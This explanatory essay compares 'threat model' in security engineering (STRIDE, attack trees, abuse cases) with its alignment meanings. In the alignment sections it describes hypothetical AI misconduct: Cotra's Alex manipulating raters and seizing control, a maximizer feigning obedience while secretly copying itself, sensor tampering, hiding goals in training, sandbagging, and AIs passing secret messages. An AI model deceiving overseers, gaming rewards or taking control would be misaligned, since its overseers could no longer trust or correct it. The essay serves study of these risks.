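Suppose a dental practice is building a website where patients book appointments. Patients log in with a password, the receptionist sees everyone's bookings, and an outside company sends reminders by text message.

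The engineers begin with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the engineers' control, here the patient, the receptionist and the text-message company. Processes are running code, here a single web application. Data stores hold information at rest, and this site has one database. Data flows are the connections, and four join the application to everything else. The diagram has nine elements in total, while Microsoft's typically had between 10 and 150.

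The next step is to draw trust boundaries, which are dotted lines wherever the two sides have different privileges. One runs between the patient's browser and the application. Larry Osterman, another Microsoft engineer, repeatedly had to tell developers not to rely on checks in the user's software, because the software connecting to the server might not be the software they wrote. Another boundary separates the application from the text-message company.

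The engineers then apply STRIDE to each element. Not every category fits every kind of element. In the scheme that Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, set out, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation; data flows and data stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service; and processes to all six. The dentist's diagram therefore raises 6 + 12 + 3 + 6 = 27 questions. Here is one threat from each category:

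| Category | Element | What could go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Patient | Someone guesses a patient's password | Limit the number of attempts |
| Tampering | Database | Someone types database commands into the search box and alters bookings | Never treat what users type as commands |
| Repudiation | Patient | A patient who missed an appointment denies having booked it | Keep a log of bookings |
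| Information disclosure | Flow to the text-message company | Reminders name the treatment, and the company's staff can read them | Send only the date and time |
| Denial of service | Web application | A script books every free slot | Limit bookings per patient |
| Elevation of privilege | Web application | A patient edits the web address and opens the receptionist's page | Check the user's role on every request |

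Microsoft's training listed four responses to a threat, in order of preference: redesign the system to remove it, use a standard defence, invent a new defence (with caution), or accept the risk. Leaving the treatment out of the reminders is a redesign, and limiting password attempts is a standard defence. The practice might accept the risk that a power cut will take the site down for an afternoon. Shostack advises looking across the whole range of threats before examining any one in depth, so that nobody worries about a burglar cutting the alarm wire while the front door has no lock.

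Last, the engineers check whether the diagram still matches the code, whether they have gone through the categories for each element, and whether every threat has a response. Here the diagram is already out of date, because the log of bookings is a new data store with its own data flow. These additions raise seven more questions, including one about repudiation, since someone could delete log entries to hide what they did.

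Applying STRIDE to a diagram element by element can miss threats that arise only from interactions between components, according to a study of a power-grid testbed cited in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review. Suppose the receptionist will update a patient's phone number over the phone, and the website sends password-reset codes by text. Each arrangement is reasonable, but together they let any convincing caller take over an account. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that larger diagrams produce an unmanageable number of threats and that STRIDE has no way of ranking them. Microsoft did add a scoring system called DREAD, but Shostack thought its undefined scales made risk assessment look more exact than it was.

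Many engineers now describe the work with four questions that don't depend on STRIDE. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, credit them to Shostack. In the dentist's case they work out like this:

- "What are we working on?" The diagram answers this.
- "What can go wrong?" The engineers used STRIDE here, but they could have brainstormed.
- "What are we going to do about it?" This covers the last column of the table, along with any risks the practice accepts.
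- "Did we do a good enough job?" This is the hardest to answer. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no agreed definition of when it is done.

The same questions appear in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, including Shostack. It defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Neither the definition nor the questions mention an attacker, and the Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

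### Attack trees and abuse cases

STRIDE starts with a part of the system and asks what could happen to it. An attack tree, a device that Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999, starts with the harm and works backwards. Here is a small one for the dentist, with invented figures for the hours of work each step would take:

- Read another patient's appointments (any one of these)
  - Guess the patient's password: 40 hours
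  - Break into the database: 200 hours
  - Take over the account (both of these)
    - Persuade the receptionist to change the phone number: 3 hours
    - Request a reset code and log in: 1 hour

The attacker will take the quickest branch where any one is enough, but the times add up where every branch is needed. Taking over the account therefore takes 4 hours, and so does the whole attack. If the receptionist starts calling the old number before changing it, that step rises to 60 hours. The takeover then takes 61 hours, but the whole attack takes only 40, because guessing the password is now the quickest way in and so the next thing for the practice to fix.

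An abuse case, or misuse case, tells one attack as a story. Software designers already write use cases, short accounts of someone using a system as intended, and an abuse case does the same for someone who means harm:

> A man phones the practice, says he is a patient's husband and gives a new phone number for her. The receptionist updates the record. The man then uses the website to reset her password, gets the code by text, logs in and finds out where she will be on Thursday afternoon.

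The template that Scandariato and colleagues gave their students also has a space for "capture points", where the designers could prevent or detect the misuse. For example, the receptionist could call the old number, or the site could refuse to reset a password for a day after the number changes. Abuse cases come with no checklist, so they rely on the writer's imagination. Scandariato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 63 students, who seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases, although the experimenters didn't assess whether the threats were correct.

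### Whether it works

Threat modelling is common, but there is little empirical evidence about it. Scandariato and colleagues ran what they believed was the first empirical study of STRIDE, on 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analyzed an online newspaper system that had no security features yet. They used the catalogue of threats in Microsoft's book, and two experts marked their reports.

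Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found, averaged 0.36. A typical team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. Finding each correct threat took about 33 minutes, not counting the time to write it up. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Spending longer didn't reliably help. In the third year, 16 other students analyzed a version with logins and permissions, and did slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

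The experts counted an overlooked threat only if it was in the catalogue, which the students had in front of them. The students missed about two thirds of the applicable threats in it, and they may have missed a larger share of everything that could go wrong. Although they were students, they had more training than Shostack assumed for most practitioners at Microsoft, which was two hours at most.

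STRIDE seemed to improve the third-year teams' thinking. They wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Beforehand, every team assumed some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. This evidence comes from only four teams, with no comparison group.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The number of threats found can therefore be a poor measure of how useful an analysis was.

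The best evidence from a working organization comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught 25 of its staff a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. Analysts state the organization's long-term objective, list the assets that support it, identify the one that all the others depend on, and then work out what could stop that asset from functioning. After an hour's class, the staff spent an average of 37 minutes each applying the method to their own jobs. They proposed 147 defensive measures in total. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved existing defences, and the rest were already in place.

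After 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had implemented at least one of their measures. After 120 days the researchers checked the city's logs. A second login step had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. New sensors on 1,331 machines had detected 541 intrusion attempts, and a one-day trial of paying outsiders to find bugs had exposed three flaws in a public web server.

These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group. A second login step is standard advice, and a consultant with a checklist might have recommended it too. Stevens and colleagues answer that the city was already following the applicable standards and still hadn't taken these measures. An hour of structured thought seems to have led the city to do work it had neglected, but it is still unclear whether this method works better than another.

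More recent studies are mostly about who uses threat modelling. In a community survey of more than 60 organizations, reported on the Shostack + Friends Blog, 88% of respondents said STRIDE was part of their company's approach, though people who answer a survey about threat modelling are likely to favour it. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), based on interviews with 26 industry experts, found that threat modelling was widespread but specific security requirements were sparse. This fits Shostack's distinction, since many companies review designs but fewer write down what a product must withstand.

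Volunteers work differently. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 open-source developers and found that almost all looked for threats informally, as they occurred to them. Some constantly kept an attacker's point of view in mind while coding, so the advice to think like an attacker, which baffled Microsoft's engineers, does suit some people. Others started with defences, and a few of those never asked what threat a defence was meant to stop. The researchers favoured security-related projects when recruiting, so structured methods are probably even rarer among open-source developers generally. They didn't measure whether the informal methods worked.

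Researchers have also tried using language models for part of this work. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best model sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories with 72% accuracy. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to rely on. Models have improved since then, and sorting threats is a different task from noticing them.

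### Closer to a failure story

The abuse case about the phone number is much closer to Cotra's story about Alex than an attacker specification is. Like her story, it goes step by step from an ordinary beginning to a harm, without listing everything the attacker can do. Such stories can also help people set priorities. Staff in New York turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities based on their analyses, much as Shah wanted failure stories to guide the choice of research.

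Six of the New York staff raised a danger that involves no attacker, a typing mistake in a configuration script like the one that caused a large Amazon outage in 2017. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) describes threat modelling as a systematic search for plausible threat scenarios. It adds that engineers usually leave their assumptions unstated, which an attacker specification is meant to correct.

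Writing on alignment therefore differs sharply from attacker specifications, but much less from threat modelling as engineers practise it. The main remaining difference is that engineers usually work on a particular system or design. Anyone who doubts the abuse case can test it by phoning the practice, asking for a change of number and seeing what the receptionist does. Cotra's company and its model are imaginary, so a reader who doubts a step in that story has to argue about whether it would happen.

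## What alignment researchers mean by a threat model

Alignment researchers usually define a threat model as a story, so Cotra's imaginary company fits the definition. The editors of LessWrong describe one as "a story of how a particular risk (e.g. AI) plays out". They also apply the term to risks other than AI, and list a 2023 post on whether a prion disease of deer will spread to humans. For AI, they credit Shah with a stricter version, in which a threat model ideally combines a development model (how powerful AI gets built) with a risk model (how it leads to catastrophe).

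### Why Shah wants both parts

The slides from Shah's 2021 talk show what is missing when a threat model has only one of the two parts. His first example is an old one, the utility maximizer, an AI system that scores every possible outcome and carries out whichever plan it expects to score best. Almost any such plan goes better if the system stays switched on and has more power and resources, so it has a reason to take them from people. This risk model suggests remedies. Engineers could build a system that doesn't push its score as high as possible, penalize it for having large effects on the world, or let it learn the right scores by watching what people do. But the example has no development model, so Shah puts only a shrug emoticon on the slide for how likely anyone is to build a utility maximizer.

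His next two examples have the opposite gap. Deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, trains a large neural network by trial and error, rewarding it when it does well at a task. Language models learn by filling in missing words, as in "The chef cooked the ___". Shah thought either could plausibly lead to powerful AI. But you can't tell what would go wrong from the training method alone, so he again had no answer for what could prevent the catastrophe.

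Combining the utility maximizer with one of these development models would also require an argument that the training it describes produces a utility maximizer, because Shah wants both parts to describe the same AI. A network that has learned to fill in missing words may not maximize anything. Without that argument, a remedy for utility maximizers might not help with the systems that companies build.

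Shah also offered his own threat model, which he called "bad generalization". In it, companies train neural networks on many different tasks until the networks develop general skills. Then the world changes, for example because of a pandemic. The AI system uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has large effects, but it no longer does what people want. Shah thought powerful AI would more likely than not come from networks of this kind, though he considered this debatable. This time he could list remedies, which included training the network on the right objective, inspecting its internals to check that it has learned the right concept, and deliberately searching for situations in which it generalizes badly. Researchers could also choose training data that steers it the right way, or have the system fall back on a safe routine when conditions are unlike its training. The fallback routine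 would make little sense against a utility maximizer, which is dangerous in familiar conditions too.

### A disagreement about the term

Less than three months after the talk, Shah explained his usage to Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in the field, in Christiano's *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), an online thread where Christiano took questions from other researchers on 30 April and 1 May 2021. Neel Nanda asked why people had written so little about concrete threat models for how AI leads to existential catastrophe. Nanda also asked which of the most compelling ones still had no good public account, and whether any of them would lead to very different research priorities.

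Christiano replied that it depended on what counts as a threat model. He thought of one as a model of the space of threats, which everyone can make for themselves, rather than an item on a short list that somebody might discover. He was happy to discuss particular threats that lacked a good write-up, and mentioned a family of them in which human society is so fragile that even a weak AI can take over during a collapse.

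Shah thought that he and Nanda used the phrase in the same way. On this reading, the space of threats is divided up somehow, and a threat model is one of the parts rather than the division itself. He compared this with security, where a threat model covers only the risks from an attacker with certain chosen powers. Such a model probably leaves out some situations that matter, but it does cover one part of the space. He added that people in security may hope to choose a threat model that contains all the threats they expect in reality, "so perhaps this analogy isn't the best".

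That doubt was reasonable. A protocol that withstands an attacker who controls the whole network also withstands one who only listens, so one specification of a strong attacker also covers many weaker ones. The parts of Shah's space don't contain one another in this way. A company that prevented the pandemic failure, for example, would have done nothing to stop a weak AI from taking over after society had collapsed.

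Christiano replied that, on Shah's view, he would by default think of a threat as a particular team of hackers with a particular motive, and of a threat model as a looser description. In his example, the hackers might have one or two zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about). Their goal is to knock a service offline or steal information, and they may have a collaborator inside the company, but not one with administrator privileges. He added that although the space of threats is already enormous, there would be far more possible threat models than threats. If a threat model picks out some group of threats, then ten threats allow 1,023 different threat models, and twenty allow more than a million.

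Christiano's example is close to an attacker specification. It describes the hackers' motives and tools but no events, so it isn't a story. Shah's "piece of the space" isn't a story either, although he had defined a threat model as a story in his February talk.

Christiano did discuss stories in the same thread, and thought that "threat models" was a somewhat broader or different category. He guessed at several reasons why detailed stories were rare. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and it is demoralizing to write something that readers with the right background will see is wrong, especially if some people hold the mistake against your general view. Stories also take a long time to write, and it isn't clear what to do with them once they're written. Finally, many of the people most interested in the future expected AI to advance so abruptly that there wasn't much of a story to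 tell.

This surprised Nanda, who had assumed that researchers often chose their work based on a threat model. Someone who fears a world run by AI systems that people can't understand would presumably work on different problems from someone who fears a utility maximizer with a slightly wrong objective. Christiano agreed that most researchers had expectations about such things, including how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences, but he considered stating those expectations different from working out a particular story in detail.

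### DeepMind's survey of ten accounts

In November 2022, Kenton, Shah and their colleagues summarized ten threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review*. They sorted the models by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to catastrophe.

They used two causes. In specification gaming, the feedback during training is itself faulty, so the system learns to do what earns a reward instead of what people wanted. An AI system that learns to make money, for example, might manipulate markets illegally. In goal misgeneralization, the system behaves well in training but has picked up the wrong goal, and this becomes visible only when circumstances change, as in Shah's pandemic. There were also two routes. One is misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system gains power in ways that nobody intended. The other is the interaction of many systems, none of which has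 to be plotting anything. The ten accounts fell into four groups:

- Five combine both causes and lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith's and Cotra's are here, and so is one by Shah that reduces training to a simple loop: change the network slightly at random, keep the change if the network does better, and repeat. Shah expects the loop to produce something that compares plans by their results. If it happened to value paperclips, it would pass over buying a million with its designers' money, because they would notice and turn it off. It would prefer to obey them while secretly looking for a way to copy itself to other computers.
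- Two rely on goal misgeneralization alone and lead to power-seeking. Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities carry over to fields like physics and bioengineering but the methods that kept its aims in check stop working. Evan Hubinger compares three well-behaved models to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. The first shares God's values, the second studies the Bible in order to follow it, and the third doesn't care about it but wants to stay out of Hell. Hubinger thinks that training is most likely to produce a Pascal.
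- One relies on specification gaming alone and leads to power-seeking. Michael Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for keeping a room at a set temperature. It experiments to find out whether the reward depends on the room or on the number the sensor shows. When it finds that the number is what counts, it tampers with the sensor.
- Two begin with specification gaming and end in catastrophe through many systems together. In Andrew Critch's story, companies that don't automate go out of business, and the automated ones that remain gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In the first part of "What failure looks like", Christiano describes AI systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure until human values no longer shape where society is heading.

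The reviewers judged each account as a guide to research and listed its strengths and weaknesses. They liked Shah's loop because it left out unimportant information and would still apply if companies found a different way to build powerful AI, but they thought the missing detail made the danger harder to judge for current technology. The specifics that made Ngo's account easier to investigate could also go out of date. A research team wants an account specific enough to suggest an experiment and general enough to still apply when the technology changes, and these aims conflict.

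Other comments were about plausibility. Readers found Critch's story plausible because competition already causes similar problems, as with fossil fuel companies, but some thought the scenario would no longer threaten humanity's existence if people could align each individual system. Soares offered little explicit argument and relied heavily on an analogy with human evolution. Cohen and colleagues stated seven assumptions, which made their account easy to argue about, but defended each only briefly.

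The companion post in Vika's series, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, gives the group's own consensus on which threat model would most likely be behind an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one happened. In their development model, companies scale up deep learning and refine the resulting models with human feedback, without needing many more fundamental innovations. In their risk model, a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, with slightly more of the second, produces a system that plans towards its own ends and seeks power. The system hides this during training, tools for looking inside networks fail to reveal it, and key decision-makers don't understand the danger in time.

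The researchers reached that consensus by taking the catastrophe as given and asking how it came about, so it leaves open how likely the catastrophe is. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a significant amount of work, but said that no argument had persuaded him to expect it by default. Companies were then running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn from this to pursue short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-range goals that power-seeking requires.

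*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a 2023 response, calls the sorting inadequate because it doesn't distinguish finely enough between the causes of misalignment in some of the accounts. It also uses "risk model" for a complete account, whereas Shah used the term for only one of the two parts.

### Cotra's story in five steps

Of the ten accounts, Cotra's fits Shah's two-part pattern especially well. Its three assumptions serve as the development model:

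1. AI companies race forward. They try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
2. Human feedback on diverse tasks, the method Magma uses, scales a long way. Larger models and harder tasks eventually produce AI that can do frontier research on its own, without any change to the basic method.
3. Safety efforts are naive. Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

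Cotra argues that if all three assumptions hold, misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over. She thought the second assumption plausible enough to explore. She adopted the other two without claiming to believe them, because conversations about AI takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to work out first what would happen if they did nothing special.

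The risk model is the story of Alex:

1. Magma trains Alex to be good at a wide range of tasks and to behave safely, as far as human raters can tell.
2. Alex becomes a creative planner with a broad understanding of how the world works.
3. Alex comes to understand its own position, including that it is a machine-learning model, how Magma trains it, and how the people at Magma think.
4. While people are in control, Alex plays what Cotra calls the training game. The raters make systematic mistakes, so Alex earns the most by always appearing safe and manipulating them when that pays.
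5. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. People understand less and less of what the copies do, until Alex can achieve more by seizing control than by giving people what they want.

The first two steps are premises, and Cotra argues that the other three are likely to follow from them by default. The last step doesn't depend on what Alex is after. If Alex wants reward, taking control lets it keep its own rewards high indefinitely. If it wants something else, control gives it the freedom, security and resources to pursue that. Catching Alex in an early attempt may not help much. The easiest response would be to penalize the attempt, and Cotra expects this would push Alex to be more patient and calculating, which would make later warning signs harder to see.

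Cotra thought the most likely future was one in which progress is slower, different models specialize in different work, and companies keep training them while they are in use. She chose the simpler scenario partly because it is easier to explain. She had also met machine-learning researchers who found the simpler scenario much more likely than she did but were less worried about it, and she hoped to show them why it was dangerous. Kenton, Shah and their colleagues thought she could have simplified it further, because a similar threat would arise if Magma released Alex in stages or used any kind of training that produced a competent, creative planner.

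### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes an argument about a whole class of AI systems, which he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what they could do by gaining and keeping power over people.

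The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each one a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold. The last column shows the result at each stage:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
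| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

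Carlsmith rounded this to about 5%, and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried lower and higher figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that multiplying a chain of guesses can introduce its own biases. He soon raised his estimate, and in a May 2022 note in the later version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he put the overall probability above 10%.

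Laying the argument out this way lets readers see where they disagree. Shah put his own numbers into the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He explained in his Alignment Newsletter that he then decided he had set the fourth premise too low, and moved to about 4%. The remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate came mainly from Shah's greater optimism about possible remedies. A reader today might treat the first premise, a forecast made in 2021, as certain, which would give 7.9% if Carlsmith's other five figures stayed the same.

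Cotra's steps are events in the life of one company and one model, while Carlsmith's second and third premises are claims about incentives and the difficulty of an engineering problem. Many different sequences of events could make those premises true. If Magma released Alex in stages, one detail of Cotra's story would be wrong, but the conclusion would probably still hold. But if Carlsmith's third premise were false, his argument would no longer support its conclusion, although he acknowledges that a catastrophe could still happen in some other way.

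The contrast isn't perfect. Cotra describes her story as an illustration of an argument, and most of her post defends the reasoning behind each step. Carlsmith felt that his general picture was "a very specific way things could go", and suspected that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong. But the contrast is clear enough to be a problem for the definitions, because Carlsmith's report fits neither LessWrong's nor Shah's. It lacks the story that LessWrong's requires and the development model that Shah's requires. Shah and the other reviewers complained about the missing development model, but still included the report in their list of threat models.

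### The phrase in 2025 and 2026

The term is still used loosely. *Week 4*, a session in MIT's current course on AI safety, is titled "Threat Models". It begins with the general ideas that a highly capable system need not have good values and that many different goals would lead a system to protect itself and acquire resources. It then surveys dangers ranging from AI-enabled bioterrorism to people gradually losing their influence over society, and closes with a narrative scenario of the next few years. A student could reasonably conclude that a threat model is a general idea about AI systems, a particular danger, or a scenario.

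Researchers still group Cotra and Carlsmith together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviews "threat models for loss of control" and covers both. Its summary of Cotra gives her claim that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably ends in a loss of control, but leaves out Alex. It also includes an argument by Leonard Dung, in which developers build misaligned AI because alignment is extremely hard, and the AI then tries to disempower humanity because that would help with a wide range of goals. The review seems to classify something as a threat model by its conclusion, regardless of its form.

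People who design tests of AI systems use the term differently. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses "threat modelling" to mean defining categories of threat that could arise from AI systems with certain capabilities. One of its examples is that AI might help cybersecurity experts create weapons that only governments could make before. The paper uses "risk scenario" for a story about a particular attack, with a class of targets and a time frame, and describes it as "a particular manifestation of a threat model". Under LessWrong's definition, the story would itself be the threat model rather than one of many possible instances of it.

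The posts that LessWrong files under its definition, which run to July 2026, are just as mixed. Judging by their titles, "How Misaligned AI Personas Lead to Human Extinction – Step by Step" (July 2025) tells a story, "Alignment Is Not One Problem: A 3D Map of AI Risk" (December 2025) offers a map, and "A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI" (March 2026) offers a matrix. "The Simplest Case for AI Catastrophe" (February 2026) seems to be an argument, based on a closely related piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*. That piece argues that many future AI systems will pursue goals, that developers can't easily check what those goals are, and that alignment methods will become more brittle as the systems grow more capable. It concludes that superhuman systems with even slightly wrong goals could be catastrophic for humanity. Like Carlsmith's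 report, it makes claims about AI systems in general.

### Map, region, story and argument

Alignment researchers therefore use "threat model" for at least four things. They differ most clearly in what would count as a fault in each:

| Sense | What it is | Example | What would be wrong with a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | A way of dividing up the whole space of threats | DeepMind's two causes and two routes | A real danger has no place on it |
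| Region | All the threats that share certain features | Specification gaming that leads to power-seeking | It contains nothing likely or important |
| Story | A sequence of events that ends in harm | Alex and Magma | One of the steps could not happen |
| Argument | Premises that support a conclusion about harm | Carlsmith's six premises | A premise is false, or the conclusion doesn't follow |

Christiano was thinking of the map when he answered Nanda, and Shah of the region. The same worry can appear in all four forms. Suppose a researcher fears that AI systems will learn to hide their mistakes from the people who rate them. On a map, this is one of many ways training can go wrong. As a region, it includes every system that learns to hide its mistakes, whoever builds it and whatever happens afterwards. Cotra's story follows one such system from its first training to its takeover. A researcher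 making an argument would try to show that raters can't catch every mistake, that training therefore rewards concealment, and that concealment on a large enough scale causes people to lose control.

Two researchers can therefore agree about a threat model in one sense and disagree about it in another. Someone may find the story of Alex far-fetched and still think that similar scenarios deserve most of the field's effort, which is close to Cotra's own position.

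Of the four, a region is closest to an attacker specification, because it covers every case that fits a description. Shah's analogy was sound to that extent. But alignment researchers usually define a region by a cause and an outcome. "Specification gaming that leads to power-seeking", for example, doesn't specify what information the AI system has, which computers it can reach or how many attempts it gets. An engineer would need all of these details before testing a defence against it.

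## Uses that combine the two: misuse, the AI as attacker, and policy documents

AI companies do write threat models that specify an attacker's skills, money and access. Most of these concern misuse. Here is an invented example:

> A criminal gang has $50,000 and two members who can program, but nobody who can find new flaws in software. The gang uses an AI model to find one in a program that hospitals use for patient records. The gang then breaks into forty hospitals over a weekend, encrypts the records and demands a ransom.

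The opening sentence briefly specifies the attacker, and the rest is a failure story. The company needs the attacker specification because a government's hackers could probably carry out this attack without the AI model, while the gang couldn't. It needs the failure story to see which kind of help would be dangerous, since it can't work that out from the gang's skills alone.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the industry's version of this method. The forum, whose members include leading AI developers, describes threat modelling as a practice adapted from cybersecurity and national security, and includes STRIDE among the tools for it. It advises companies to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attackers are, and which vulnerabilities and intentions are in scope. Companies should then write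 what the forum calls "concrete narratives", scenarios that follow an attack from stage to stage and estimate the damage.

The company then looks for bottlenecks, the stages where most attackers get stuck and where an AI model's help would matter most. For the gang, the bottleneck is finding the flaw, so the company can test whether its model finds flaws of that kind and concentrate its safeguards on that stage.

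The forum acknowledges that companies mostly set their thresholds by how much a model helps unskilled attackers, and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Such groups may gain less from AI, which is a good reason to deal with novices first but not to leave the experts out. The forum also reports wide agreement on another threshold, which includes almost nothing about a human attacker: a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help.

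### What the companies call a threat model

Three of the largest AI developers publish documents on how they manage severe risks from their models: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the work of Google DeepMind. They use the term in several ways:

| Company | Wording | Closest sense |
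|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "the specific ways that models might pose threats" | Failure story |
| Anthropic | "catastrophic risks (i.e., threat models)" | Region, a whole class of dangers |
| OpenAI | "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" | Attacker specification |
| OpenAI | "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model (e.g., a cyberattack)" | Failure story |
| Google | "risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling" | The engineers' practice |

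OpenAI's two phrases appear a page apart. One refers to an "adversary" who tries to get dangerous help from a model. OpenAI's testers try to match what that person could achieve by using the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The other phrase describes a model that can carry out a long series of actions by itself. A model can realize a story by making its events happen, but realizing an attacker's goals, knowledge and powers makes no sense.

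Google's framework identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Its glossary uses the term "threat modelling" to explain what Google's tests are for, but has no entry for it.

The companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons briefly describe the attacker. A model meets OpenAI's lower threshold if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has one threshold for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree and another for well-funded teams that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon. Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according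 to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Here "threat model" means the danger that the threshold is supposed to catch.

The same history includes a purer example of an attacker specification, a footnote about who might steal Anthropic's models. Anthropic changed it in May 2025. Its security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a government's control, and the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. A change like this makes a security claim easier to meet without improving security, and readers can notice it only because Anthropic had written the specification down. For AI that can automate research, the current policy recommends that developers guard even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

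OpenAI also limits which capabilities it tracks most closely. Each must be measurable, and someone must be able to identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must be something nobody could have caused with earlier tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

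That criticism is fair, because a danger can be severe and still hard to measure. OpenAI's "research categories" partly answer it by covering less well understood dangers, such as a model that deliberately does worse on safety tests. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

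### Who means harm?

OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The fullest account of this division is by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They group dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because different culprits call for different defences:

- In misuse, the user is the adversary and tells the AI system to do something harmful that its developer doesn't want.
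- In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Mistakes have no adversary. An AI system running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from many people, organizations or AI systems acting together, when changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm.

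Shah and colleagues say that these areas overlap and don't cover everything. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. They also use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias a model picked up in training, and cases where training taught the model to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good.

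Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, arguing that it matters less as AI systems become agents. Misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something. After that first instruction, an agent working for a terrorist and an agent working for itself may behave identically.

Ngo added that technical problems involving an AI attacker also have counterparts involving a human one. A model that behaves well until it decides to stop resembles one in which somebody planted a hidden trigger during training. Two AI systems passing each other secret messages pose much the same problem as a person writing a jailbreak, since in both cases an input makes a model do something bad.

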